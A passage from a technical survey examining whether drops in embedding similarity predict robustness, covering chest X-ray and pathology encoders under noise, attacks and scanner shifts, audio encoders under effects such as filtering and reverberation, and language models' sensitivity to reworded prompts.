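The lowest cosine similarity was 0.33, for I-JEPA under the strongest Gaussian noise. I-JEPA also had the largest drop in AUROC, from 0.65 to 0.53 under the Boundary Attack, where its similarity was 0.39. The other three encoders lost at most 0.01 under noise and both attacks. In these tests, the encoder with the lowest similarity was also the most vulnerable, but one outlier among four is weak evidence that similarity predicts vulnerability. At the highest contrast setting, CheXWorld lost the most, and its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

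The team then tried two repairs, both confined to the layers above the encoder. The first was adversarial fine-tuning, which continued to train the predictor and classifier on clean and perturbed X-rays together. Its loss was

½ (error on the clean image) + ½ (error on the perturbed image) + (1 − similarity),

where the similarity is between the predictor's outputs for the two images. The other repair was a codebook of 128 learned vectors. It divides the encoder's output into a grid and replaces the features at each position with the nearest vector in the codebook. A small perturbation should then have no effect, because the nearest vector stays the same. The codebook version trained on clean images only.

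The table gives the AUROC on clean images and the average over the five perturbations at their strongest settings.

| Encoder | Original, clean | Original, perturbed | Fine-tuned, perturbed | Codebook, clean | Codebook, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

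Fine-tuning appears to help I-JEPA most, raising its score on perturbed images by 0.10 to 0.68. That is higher than the original system scored on clean images, so increased robustness cannot explain the whole gain. The original classifier was probably poorly trained, since a new linear classifier that Mansur and colleagues fitted directly to I-JEPA's embeddings of clean images reached 0.75. Further training would have improved the original system with or without perturbed images. The tests also used the same five kinds of perturbation as the fine-tuning, so they do not show how the system would handle a new one.

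For every encoder, the codebook lost more AUROC under perturbation than the original system did. Mansur and colleagues attribute this to the codebook's small size and the lack of perturbed training images. The design may also contribute, because it adds the codebook vectors to the original features instead of replacing them, which lets a perturbation bypass the codebook. With CheXWorld, the codebook still did better on perturbed images than the original system, although its AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.63 while the original system's fell from 0.58 to 0.54.

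### Training on the measure

After fine-tuning, the cosine similarity at the predictor's output was above 0.97 in nearly every test. This figure is not independent evidence of robustness, because the loss directly rewarded high similarity. The encoder itself had not changed, so its embeddings were as sensitive as before and other systems that used them would not benefit.

Training an encoder only to minimize sensitivity can make it useless, because the easiest way to make every edited image match its original is to give all images the same embedding.

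Liu and colleagues came close to producing one. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on 20,000 ImageNet photographs to resist JPEG compression. Let f be the original encoder, f′ the fine-tuned one and x′ a compressed copy of the image x. Training minimised the average of

−cos(f′(x), f′(x′)) − λ cos(f(x), f′(x)).

The first term pulls the embedding of the compressed copy towards that of the original image. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the original image's new embedding close to its old one.

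| λ | DivergenceRadius | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31 |

Without the second term, the encoder got the best robustness score in the table, but its accuracy was barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Besides collapsing towards a constant, the encoder may also have rotated all the image embeddings together. This would not affect the first term, but it would misalign the image embeddings with the text embeddings that the zero-shot classifier relies on. The second term prevents both collapse and rotation.

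With λ = 1, fine-tuning reduced the radius from 0.084 to 0.06 and lowered accuracy on unedited images by about 0.4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues judged the repair by similarity, radius and accuracy on unedited images, but did not report accuracy on compressed images, the measure a user would want the repair to improve.

The second term can take other forms. The contractive auto-encoder of Rifai and colleagues is trained to reconstruct the input, and the loss that Mansur and colleagues used includes the classification error. Each term preserves different information. A classification term preserves only the information needed for the chosen task, whereas a term that keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones preserves the old encoder's faults as well as its strengths. With microscope images of tissue, researchers have also tried pushing the embeddings of different images apart.

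### The same tissue on different scanners

Many hospitals now scan the stained tissue slides that pathologists use to diagnose cancer, so that software can analyse them. Scanners differ in colour, sharpness and compression, and laboratories differ in how they stain, which produces realistic perturbations that can be large. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) measured how well a detector found dividing cells, using the F1 score, which combines the share of cells found with the share of detections that are correct. The average score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single different scanner. A standard measure of the distance between the two sets of images did not reflect this drop.

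*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson et al., 2026) tested 14 encoders on 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, each scanned on five scanners to isolate the scanner's effect. For each encoder, the study averaged the embeddings of a slide's image tiles and compared the averages across scanners.

The most stable encoder by cosine distance was a ResNet trained on everyday photographs, but it was among the worst at matching a slide from one scanner to the same slide among all those from another. The ResNet placed all slides close together, so the short distance a slide moved when the scanner changed was easily enough to leave it closer to other slides than to its match. Although nobody had trained it to be insensitive, it shared the fault of a constant embedding to a lesser degree, since it was stable partly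 because it separated slides poorly. Its diagnostic predictions were also clearly less accurate than those of the larger pathology encoders, so ranking the encoders by similarity drop would have put one of the least useful first.

The matching test distinguished the encoders much better. For one pair of scanners, CONCHv1.5, an encoder trained on images with captions, matched 81.8% of slides correctly, while Phikon-v2 matched 25.8%. As a check on the method, the test was also run on two scanners of the same model, and every encoder matched the slides almost perfectly.

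Thiringer and colleagues then trained classifiers on the embeddings to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers. The AUROC was mostly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so a fixed threshold could classify the same slide differently depending on the scanner. Agreement between scanners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on one biomarker to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on another. Encoders with more stable embeddings tended to have higher agreement, but the most stable encoders were not the most accurate.

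Chai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours. They found encouraging robustness to changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

### Measures that can compare encoders

The failure of plain cosine distance suggests comparing the effect of a nuisance, such as the hospital, with the effect of something that matters, such as the diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the Robustness Index for this purpose. In the version that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) use in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, one looks at the nearest neighbours of each image and counts two kinds. SO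 neighbours have the same diagnosis but come from another hospital, and OS neighbours have another diagnosis but come from the same hospital. The index is

SO / (SO + OS).

An encoder cannot raise this score by shrinking all its distances, because doing so doesn't change the order of the neighbours. If the images came from two equally common hospitals and had two equally common diagnoses, an encoder that ignored the image would score about 0.5.

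De Jong and colleagues found that all ten encoders they tested strongly represented which hospital an image came from, and that classification errors tended to involve images of other classes from the same hospital. Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 encoders and 34 medical centres, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 in that study. Using more robust encoders and correcting their embeddings reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

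Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, criticise the index for leaving out many images. An image counts only if it has at least one neighbour of either kind, and on Camelyon, a set of 20,400 image tiles labelled as tumour or normal, only 10% to 46% of the tiles qualified, depending on the encoder. The alternative that they propose, CRoMa, searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest images of each kind. If d_SO and d_OS are the average cosine distances to these images, the score is

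(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the score. If a tile's distance is 0.2 to images with the same diagnosis and 0.3 to images from the same hospital with a different diagnosis, its score is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2, which was the median for the best encoders on Camelyon. The worst encoder had a median of −0.44, so its typical tile was much closer to images from the same hospital with a different diagnosis than to images with the same diagnosis. For all 20 encoders, the average score on each encoder's worst tenth of tiles was negative.

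Grisi and colleagues also ran the comparison across encoders that the Liu study lacks. They trained linear classifiers on training sets in which the link between hospital and diagnosis ranged from absent to perfect. Such a link can lead a classifier to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each classifier lost. Across the 20 encoders, higher CRoMa scores correlated with smaller losses, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals that appeared in training and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones.

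This is much better evidence that a score computed from embeddings can help choose between encoders, but it concerns a particular kind of damage that the researchers built into the training data. The score also requires labels for both diagnosis and hospital, which measuring a drop in similarity does not. CRoMa's formula may matter less than the comparison behind it. The Robustness Index predicted the losses about as well, and ranking the encoders by how accurately a simple classifier could identify the hospital almost reversed CRoMa's order (a correlation of −0.94).

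Even among relative measures, model rankings depend on the perturbation. Virchow2 shared the highest median CRoMa on Camelyon, where hospitals differ in staining as well as scanning, but it was among the worst at keeping the same neighbours in the Stockholm experiment, where only the scanner changed. CONCH did well in both tests.

### Pulling together and pushing apart

*Mind the Gap* (2022), an early attempt to make a network less sensitive to the scanner, describes pre-training that steadily reduced the cosine distance between embeddings of the same tissue from different scanners. The network still outlined tumours better on some scanners than on others, so aligning the embeddings was not enough on its own. Skip connections in the network carry image detail around the layer where the distance was measured, and scanner differences may have passed through them.

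Contrastive training adds a term to the loss that prevents the representations from collapsing. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) applied a contrastive loss while training for a specific task. This loss draws together scans of the same specimen from different machines and separates scans of different specimens from the same machine.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents SPECTRA, which applies the idea to the encoder itself. Each training step takes tiles from 900 places in the tissue under two combinations of scanner and stain. For each tile from one combination, the encoder has to pick out the matching tile among the 900 from the other. Apart from some extra weighting, the loss for one tile is

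−log( exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ),

where s₊ is the cosine similarity to the matching tile, the sum runs over all 900 candidates and τ is 0.07. If the embedding is constant, all the similarities are equal and the loss is log 900, or about 6.8, the same as for random guessing. An encoder that tells the places apart can bring it close to zero. Because all the candidates come from the same scanner and stain, recognising the scanner does not help.

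SPECTRA raised the Robustness Index of all seven encoders in the study, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. The index was also used to decide when to stop training, so these figures may slightly overstate the improvement. Stronger evidence is that average AUROC rose for every encoder on 38 slide classification tasks not used in training. The drawbacks included less reliable predicted probabilities for several encoders and a slight decline in how often neighbouring tiles shared a class.

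The embeddings can also be corrected without changing the encoder. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) use other regions of the same slide to estimate how the scanner has shifted an embedding. Their method reduced the mean distance between embeddings from different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. The ResNet and *Mind the Gap* results show that a shorter distance does not guarantee better diagnoses.

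Sometimes the problem arises after the embedding has been computed. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, trained small networks to imitate large pathology encoders at recognising dividing cells, then tested them on images from a scanner not used in training. Imitation raised the AUROC of a small ResNet from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the large model. Its F1 score hardly changed, going from 0.711 to between 0.704 and 0.725, while the large models scored between 0.767 and 0.814.

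Much of the problem was that the threshold no longer suited the small network's scores on the new scanner. Gao and colleagues used the best large model's predictions on unlabelled images to shift those scores by a constant. This raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, as high as with a threshold chosen using the correct labels. The shift did not change the embeddings or the ranking of the cells, so a similarity score or an AUROC would have stayed the same.

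## Audio embeddings under filtering, gain and reverberation

A drop in similarity measures how far an embedding has turned but not in which direction. Audio is well suited to studying the direction because most common changes to a recording can be made gradually. A tester can lower the volume one decibel at a time, or lengthen an echo little by little, and track how the embedding moves.

### Three distances for street microphones

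Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound*, wanted to know how encoders would cope with the varied microphones and surroundings of city noise sensors. They altered recordings in four ways:

- High-pass filters removed the frequencies below a cutoff of 100 to 4,000 Hz.
- Low-pass filters removed the frequencies above a cutoff of 8,000 down to 400 Hz, much as water in a windscreen muffles a microphone.
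- Gain changed the volume by 3 to 30 dB, to imitate differences in distance from the source.
- Reverberation imitated reflections from walls and buildings.

They tested two encoders, YAMNet and OpenL3, on about 8,000 short clips of city sounds and 1,380 longer street recordings. YAMNet had learned to classify labelled sounds, while OpenL3 had trained without labels by predicting whether a sound and a picture came from the same video.

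The study compared three distances between the original and perturbed embeddings. The first is the average similarity drop. The second, the cophenetic correlation distance, concerns how the clips group together. A clustering program builds a tree by merging the closest embeddings first, and records the distance at which each pair of clips joins the same branch. It does this before and after the perturbation, and the score is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. The third, the Fréchet audio distance, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of embeddings and compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

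‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Three imaginary changes show how the distances can disagree.

| Change to the embeddings | Similarity drop | Cophenetic | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All double in length | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| All shift by the same vector | above 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| Clips swap embeddings with one another | above 0 | above 0 | 0 |

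The distances disagreed on the real results too. YAMNet's embeddings moved more than OpenL3's by the first two distances, but on the city clips OpenL3's moved more by the Fréchet distance. To see which distance mattered, Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original embeddings and tested it on the perturbed ones. The Fréchet distance followed the loss of accuracy most closely as each perturbation grew stronger. But used alone, it would have made OpenL3 look like the worse choice for the city clips, so they recommend using it together with the cophenetic distance.

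Srivastava and colleagues conclude that OpenL3 is a more robust encoder than YAMNet, but this depends on the definition of robustness. OpenL3's accuracy fell more steeply, although it started higher and even its lowest accuracy was better than YAMNet's. YAMNet's embeddings also separated the classes poorly before any perturbation, so a small movement was enough to rearrange the groups.

Both encoders were more robust to gain and reverberation than to filtering, which removes some frequencies. OpenL3 was surprisingly sensitive to low-pass filters. Heavily compressed videos tend to have visible flaws and to lose high frequencies, so an encoder trained to match sound with pictures might learn to use missing high frequencies as a cue for matching. Srivastava and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it.

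### Following the path

*Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the path an embedding follows as an effect grows stronger, instead of comparing distances. It tests OpenL3 (512 dimensions); PANNs (2,048), which is trained to label sounds; and CLAP (1,024), which is trained to match sounds with written descriptions. The tests use 6,705 three-second music excerpts, sorted by 11 instruments.

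Each effect had one setting to vary. Gain ran from −40 to +5 dB, the low-pass cutoff from 18,333 down to 1,600 Hz, and the size of the simulated room for reverberation from very small to very large. The fourth effect, bitcrushing, stores each audio sample with fewer bits, from 15 down to 4. With 4 bits, a sample can take only 16 values, which makes the sound harsh and distorted.

The team visualised the paths with UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while mostly keeping neighbours together. Reverberation mostly produced continuous paths, although the untreated excerpt sometimes lay apart from even its mildest treated version. Low-pass filtering usually produced broken paths. The continuous paths were roughly straight, but their directions differed between excerpts. PANNs embeddings hardly changed under bitcrushing until the depth fell below about 10 bits.

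UMAP can bend or break a path when it reduces the number of dimensions, so the maps are only suggestive. Deng and colleagues therefore used a measurement made in the full embedding space.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) relates two groups of measurements made on the same items. It computes a weighted sum of each group, using the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. A doctor could use it to find which combination of blood tests correlates most strongly with which combination of symptoms.

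Here the first group is the coordinates of an embedding x and the second is a single number, the strength y of the effect. The problem reduces to finding a direction u for which the projection u·x correlates best with y. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, c lists the covariance of each coordinate with y, and σ is the standard deviation of y, the correlation is

u·c / (σ √(uᵀΣu)).

It is largest when u is proportional to Σ⁻¹c, the direction that ordinary linear regression would find. The formula gives a high value to a direction that tracks the strength reliably, even if the embeddings barely move along it.

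For example, suppose that two excerpts' embeddings start at the origin, and that an effect of strength t moves one by (t, 3t) and the other by (t, −3t). The first coordinate always equals t, so CCA gives the direction (1, 0) with a perfect correlation. But each embedding's squared displacement is t² + 9t² = 10t², and only a tenth of that is along (1, 0). The rest is in the second coordinate, where the two excerpts move in opposite directions.

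Deng and colleagues replaced the strengths with their ranks and found one direction per instrument, shared by all its excerpts. They scored each direction by the squared rank correlation between the projection and the strength, which is 1 if the projection always rises with the strength, even if not linearly. The table gives averages over the 11 instruments.

| Encoder | Low-pass filter | Reverberation | Bitcrushing | Gain |
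|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenL3 | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.983 | 0.965 |
| PANNs | 0.926 | 0.891 | 0.696 | 0.979 |
| CLAP | 0.993 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

Most of these correlations are very high, so one direction is usually enough to tell how strong the effect is. The correlation is lowest for PANNs under bitcrushing because the embeddings barely move over half the range of settings. This is the most stable case in the table, so a low correlation does not necessarily indicate erratic behaviour.

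### One direction, many dimensions

To test whether this direction accounted for the whole movement, Deng and colleagues ran CCA again on each excerpt separately, which gave one direction per excerpt. They then applied singular value decomposition to these directions. This method finds the perpendicular axes that best account for a set of vectors and gives each axis a singular value for its importance. If an effect moved every excerpt the same way, the first singular value would be much larger than the others. Instead, the values decreased slowly, and the directions were spread over many dimensions. The researchers conclude that the encoders do not linearize the effects overall, meaning that an effect does not produce the same straight movement for every recording.

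The evidence from single excerpts is weaker than it looks. The squared rank correlation was exactly 1 for every excerpt, encoder and effect, which the study takes as proof that each embedding moves steadily along some direction. But bit depth has only 12 whole-number settings, from 4 to 15, and in 512 dimensions even 12 random points will nearly always fall in any chosen order along some direction. The same is true of any effect with fewer settings than the embedding has dimensions. Many directions then fit a single excerpt perfectly, and the one CCA returns may depend on small irregularities in the embedding's path. Some of the spread across dimensions could come from having so many directions that fit. The shared directions in the table are more convincing, because each one had to fit about 600 excerpts per instrument.

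### Removing an effect by projection

If an effect did move all embeddings along one direction w of length 1, removing it would be easy. One would replace each embedding x with

(I − wwᵀ)x,

which deletes the component along w and keeps everything else. Wang, Richard and McFee (2023), in *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings*, had already used this formula to delete the direction that best separated two collections of instrument recordings. Classifiers trained on one collection then generally did modestly better on the other.

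In the 2025 study, the same three researchers and Victor Deng tried it on audio effects. They estimated the direction in several ways, including CCA, the average displacement and the main axis of the displacements, and also deleted several directions at once. They then trained instrument classifiers on clean excerpts and tested them on altered ones, or the reverse. Deleting the CCA direction made almost no difference. Deleting the average displacement often raised the AUROC by 0.003 to 0.01, but sometimes lowered it by as much. In most cases the classifiers stayed about as sensitive to the effects as before.

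The two-dimensional example shows one reason, since both CCA and the average displacement give the direction (1, 0), and deleting it leaves nine tenths of the squared movement in place. The classifier may also have hardly used the deleted direction. If a linear classifier has weights v, deleting w changes its score by (v·w)(w·x), which is close to zero when v and w are nearly at right angles, as two unrelated directions nearly always are in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

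### Whether different sounds share a direction

Later studies mostly support the finding that an effect is easy to detect in embeddings but shifts the embeddings of different sounds differently. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, trained linear models to predict reverberation time and loudness from embeddings of noise, single notes, speech and music. The models explained 67% to 95% of the variation in reverberation time and 76% to 99% in loudness.

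The directions learned from different sets of recordings were only partly aligned. For reverberation, the directions from two sets of full music recordings were 31 degrees apart, while those from speech and single notes were 62 degrees apart. Unrelated directions would be about 88 degrees apart. For loudness, the angles were between 53 and 73 degrees. Some of the difference may come from the method, since each model also has to cancel out the other variation in its own recordings. The study also found that two speech encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM Large, retain no information about loudness. They are invariant to gain by design because they bring every recording to a standard volume before processing it.

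Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025), in *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, tested whether applying equalisation or reverberation that listeners associate with a word such as "warm" or "spacious" moves a sound's embedding towards the word's embedding. Depending on the encoder, it did so in 52.5% to 78.3% of cases. The embeddings of all three test sounds (a guitar, a piano and a classical ensemble) moved towards the word's embedding for only 22.5% to 47.5% of the combinations of word and effect.

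In *Masked Contrastive Pre-Training Improves Music Audio Key Detection*, Yonay, Hammond and Yang (2026) trained linear maps to imitate audio effects in the embedding space of the music encoder Myna, and report that most effects could be imitated accurately. They infer that each effect corresponds to a direction. That does not follow, because a linear map can move different embeddings in different directions, as a rotation does. Their result is compatible with effects that move embeddings along many dimensions, and it suggests that correcting an effect may take a full matrix instead of deleting a single direction.

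### Projection against background noise

Projection has worked better against added noise. Shukla, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Rectified Iterative Self-supervised Manifold Denoising under Severe Acoustic Shift*, subtracted clean CLAP embeddings from noisy ones and found that 60 directions accounted for over 90% of the squared change. The embeddings have 512 dimensions, so the change was concentrated but far from one-dimensional. Their correction rotates the noisy embeddings towards the text embeddings of the class names, removes 60 directions and shifts each group of embeddings towards its class name. On city sounds with background noise, it raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.7%.

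Most of that improvement came from the rotation, which reached 68.4% by itself. Deleting the 60 directions added about three points. The full method also raised accuracy on clean recordings, from 78.4% to 85.6%, so part of the improvement is unrelated to noise. The improvement was much larger at the loudest noise level, where accuracy rose from 32.7% to 57.5%. When the recordings came from different devices, the method lowered accuracy from 17.4% to 15.6%. A change of device is more like the filtering in the earlier studies than like added noise.

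Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, recorded the internal activations of language models that accept sound, using pure noise and clean requests as inputs. They then selected only the noise directions that were nearly at right angles to the main directions for clean requests. Deleting these directions improved accuracy by 6.7% over existing noise removal methods. Ordinary noise removal, which cleans the sound before the model receives it, helped only a little and sometimes made the results worse.

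Projection may work better for noise than for filtering because noise adds much the same sound to every recording, which pulls the embeddings towards a common region. A filter removes different sounds from each recording, depending on its content.

### Large movements that do little harm

Speech provides the clearest evidence that direction matters. Kovalev and Manocha (2026, *Quieter Than the Room*) added seven sounds, such as church bells, insects and white noise, to speech recordings. They measured how much each sound reduced similarity in speech encoders and performance on four tasks. When the sounds ran through the whole recording, the two measures ranked them similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88. This matches the results for image encoders under ordinary edits.

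They then added each sound either only during speech or only in the pauses between words. At quiet to moderate levels, sounds in the pauses moved the embeddings further but usually harmed performance less. When the speech was 20 dB stronger than the added sound, continuous sounds raised the share of wrongly transcribed words by 5.6 percentage points during speech and 0.5 points in the pauses. Ranking the two cases by similarity drop would therefore often have put them in the wrong order. Emotion recognition was a partial exception because the position of the sound affected it less.

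The embeddings in this study average over the whole recording, so a change in the pauses counts as much as a change in the words, and the added sound stands out more against a quiet background. The embeddings may also move mostly in directions that hardly affect the task's score. Kovalev and Manocha suggest this explanation but did not test it.

Embeddings can also move little while performance drops sharply. In *Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models*, Katsis, Lyberatos and colleagues (2025) plotted UMAP paths for three encoders under six effects. They judged the music encoder MERT relatively robust because its embeddings moved little, while CLAP's moved a long way. Their own emotion recognition tests do not support that ranking. From the weakest to the strongest distortion, the F1 score fell by 0.39 for MERT and 0.35 for CLAP on piano music, and by 0.43 and 0.15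 on solo instruments. Strong distortion may change the emotion a listener hears, so some of the loss may not be error, but that applies equally to both encoders.

Some of these mismatches remain even after similarity is rescaled. In *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) changed the position of a sound or the room around it. They divided each encoder's similarity drop by its average drop between unrelated recordings, to account for encoders that place all their embeddings close together. Some of the encoders whose embeddings moved least still gave the most accurate information about position and room, while some whose embeddings moved a great deal gave little.

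## Language models given reworded prompts

A tester can turn down a recording one decibel at a time, but can't change one sentence gradually into another, because there is no intermediate step between words such as "helpful" and "useful". The tester therefore needs another standard for which changes to a text are small, and has to measure how far each change moves the vectors that represent the words inside the model.

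### What counts as a small change to a text

The size of a change to a prompt depends on whether it is measured by spelling, tokens or meaning. Typing "anser" for "answer" drops one letter and leaves the meaning clear, but it can split a familiar token into several rarer ones. A synonym may change every letter of a word and still replace only one token. Inserting "not" adds only one short word but reverses the meaning.

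In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to find it. They had a language model check 100 examples of each combination of edit and test set, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted function words. The crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. This standard is fairly lenient, since a prompt can become much harder to read and still pass.

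### A bound on the change in log probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combine the two usual measures of sensitivity, the movement of an embedding and the norm of a gradient. They represent each prompt by one vector h, the hidden state at its last token, from which the model predicts the next token. Let f(h) be the log probability of a chosen next token, usually the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. If two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states h₀ and h₁, the displacement is Δh = h₁ − h₀, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

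f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ ∇f(h₀)·Δh.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. To first order, therefore,

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇f(h₀)‖ ‖Δh‖.

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the hidden state.

For example, suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with norm 0.5, and a rewording moves the hidden state by (3, 4), a distance of 5. The bound is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The first-order change is also 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which makes the token about 12 times as probable. If the rewording moves the hidden state by (4, −3) instead, the distance and the bound are the same, but the first-order change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

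To first order, an adversary reaches this limit by choosing the direction of the perturbation, as in the lemma of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Someone who rewords a prompt does not choose the direction in which the hidden state moves, so the actual change may be far from the limit.

### Eleven models and twelve templates

Liu and Chu tested eleven models from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2. The largest had about 4 billion parameters. They drew 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice test sets and put every question into 12 templates. One template lists the question and the options, and another begins by telling the model that it is a very helpful AI assistant.

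On the ARC Challenge science questions, the displacement between templates in Llama 3.2 3B rose from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient norm fell over the same layers, but not by enough to offset the rise, so the bound grew with depth, as it did in all the models. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier would cluster them, and that this makes it hard to keep the difference in log probability near zero.

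They also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, a measure of inconsistent answers. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the score and is the source of the 12 templates. When answers are either right or wrong, a question's score is the proportion of template pairs in which one template gets the right answer and the other doesn't. These scores are then averaged over questions. If a model answers a question correctly under 9 of the 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so the score for that question is 0.41. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model with an average below 0.1 as robust.

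Within each family, models with a higher bound, averaged over layers, had a higher score. But each family has only two or three models, and a straight line would fit the two Llama models perfectly whatever their values. Confidence alone could also produce the correlation, regardless of the displacement, because a model that is confident of the correct letter has a small gradient and rarely changes its answer. Zhuo and colleagues found that more confident models were more robust to rewording.

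### Typos, word order and synonyms

Liu and Chu altered one prompt in seven ways to see which rewordings change the hidden state most. They replaced a word with a near-synonym in the first half of the template, did the same in the second half, moved a few words, moved the whole instruction to the front, added typing errors, changed spaces, capitals or punctuation, and had GPT-5.4 replace one to three words with equivalents.

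Moving the instruction to the front always displaced the hidden state further than shifting a few words. In most cases, typing errors displaced it further than changes of spacing and punctuation, which displaced it further than the paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this order to tokenization, since a typo breaks up tokens and a paraphrase keeps most of them. The main text reports that reordering has a larger effect than synonyms, but the appendix reports the reverse for all models and test sets. The effect of position is also unclear. In the Qwen and Llama families, the smaller models were more sensitive to synonyms in the second half of the template, but this difference vanished or reversed in the larger models. GPT-2 and Pythia showed no such pattern.

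These comparisons measure displacement, so they need to be checked against errors in the models' answers. Romanou and colleagues measured accuracy on six multiple-choice test sets, though with different and mostly larger models. The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst edit of each kind. Word-level edits include typos, split or merged words and extra spaces. Padding means adding characters such as quotation marks or blank lines at the beginning and end of the prompt.

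| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 0.00 |

Word-level edits harmed every model more than paraphrases did, which matches the order of the displacements. The paraphrases may have had an advantage, because another language model wrote them and could have made the questions plainer. Padding fits this pattern less well, because it leaves the words intact but was the most harmful kind of edit for the smallest model in the table and nearly harmless for GPT-5.

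Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably make it more robust to changes in the prompt. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under word-level edits only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to keyboard typos in its thinking mode than in its standard mode, 14.7 points on average.

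### Large bounds with small changes

In one of Liu and Chu's own checks, the bound ranked cases in the wrong order. They computed the bound and the actual change in log probability for the correct letter, a wrong letter, and a random digit. The bound was higher for the digit than for the letters, but the digit's log probability changed much less.

Such results are likely because hidden states have many dimensions. Those of Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 coordinates, so a displacement in a random direction would typically produce a first-order change of about 1/55 of the bound. Real rewordings don't move the hidden state at random, but the derivation doesn't require them to follow the gradient either. Models can also change a lot internally and still give the same answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) splits a model's output into contributions from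 combinations of input words, and reports that 60% to 80% of the important combinations were unstable under small prompt changes that left the output the same.

The bound's increase with depth is also weaker evidence than it seems. For a given pair of prompts, the log probability changes by a single amount, but each layer gives a different bound on that change. If all these bounds were valid, the smallest would make the larger ones in later layers uninformative.

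The bounds from the early layers are not valid, however. If two templates both end in "Answer:", the last token's vector is identical in both prompts before the first layer of Llama, which encodes word order only inside the attention step. The displacement and the bound are then both 0, but the predictions can still differ because later layers draw on the earlier words through attention. The derivation assumes that the prediction depends only on the last token's hidden state, which is true only at the top of the network. The displacement starts near zero and must at first grow because the last token's vector contains little about the rest of the prompt until attention brings it in.

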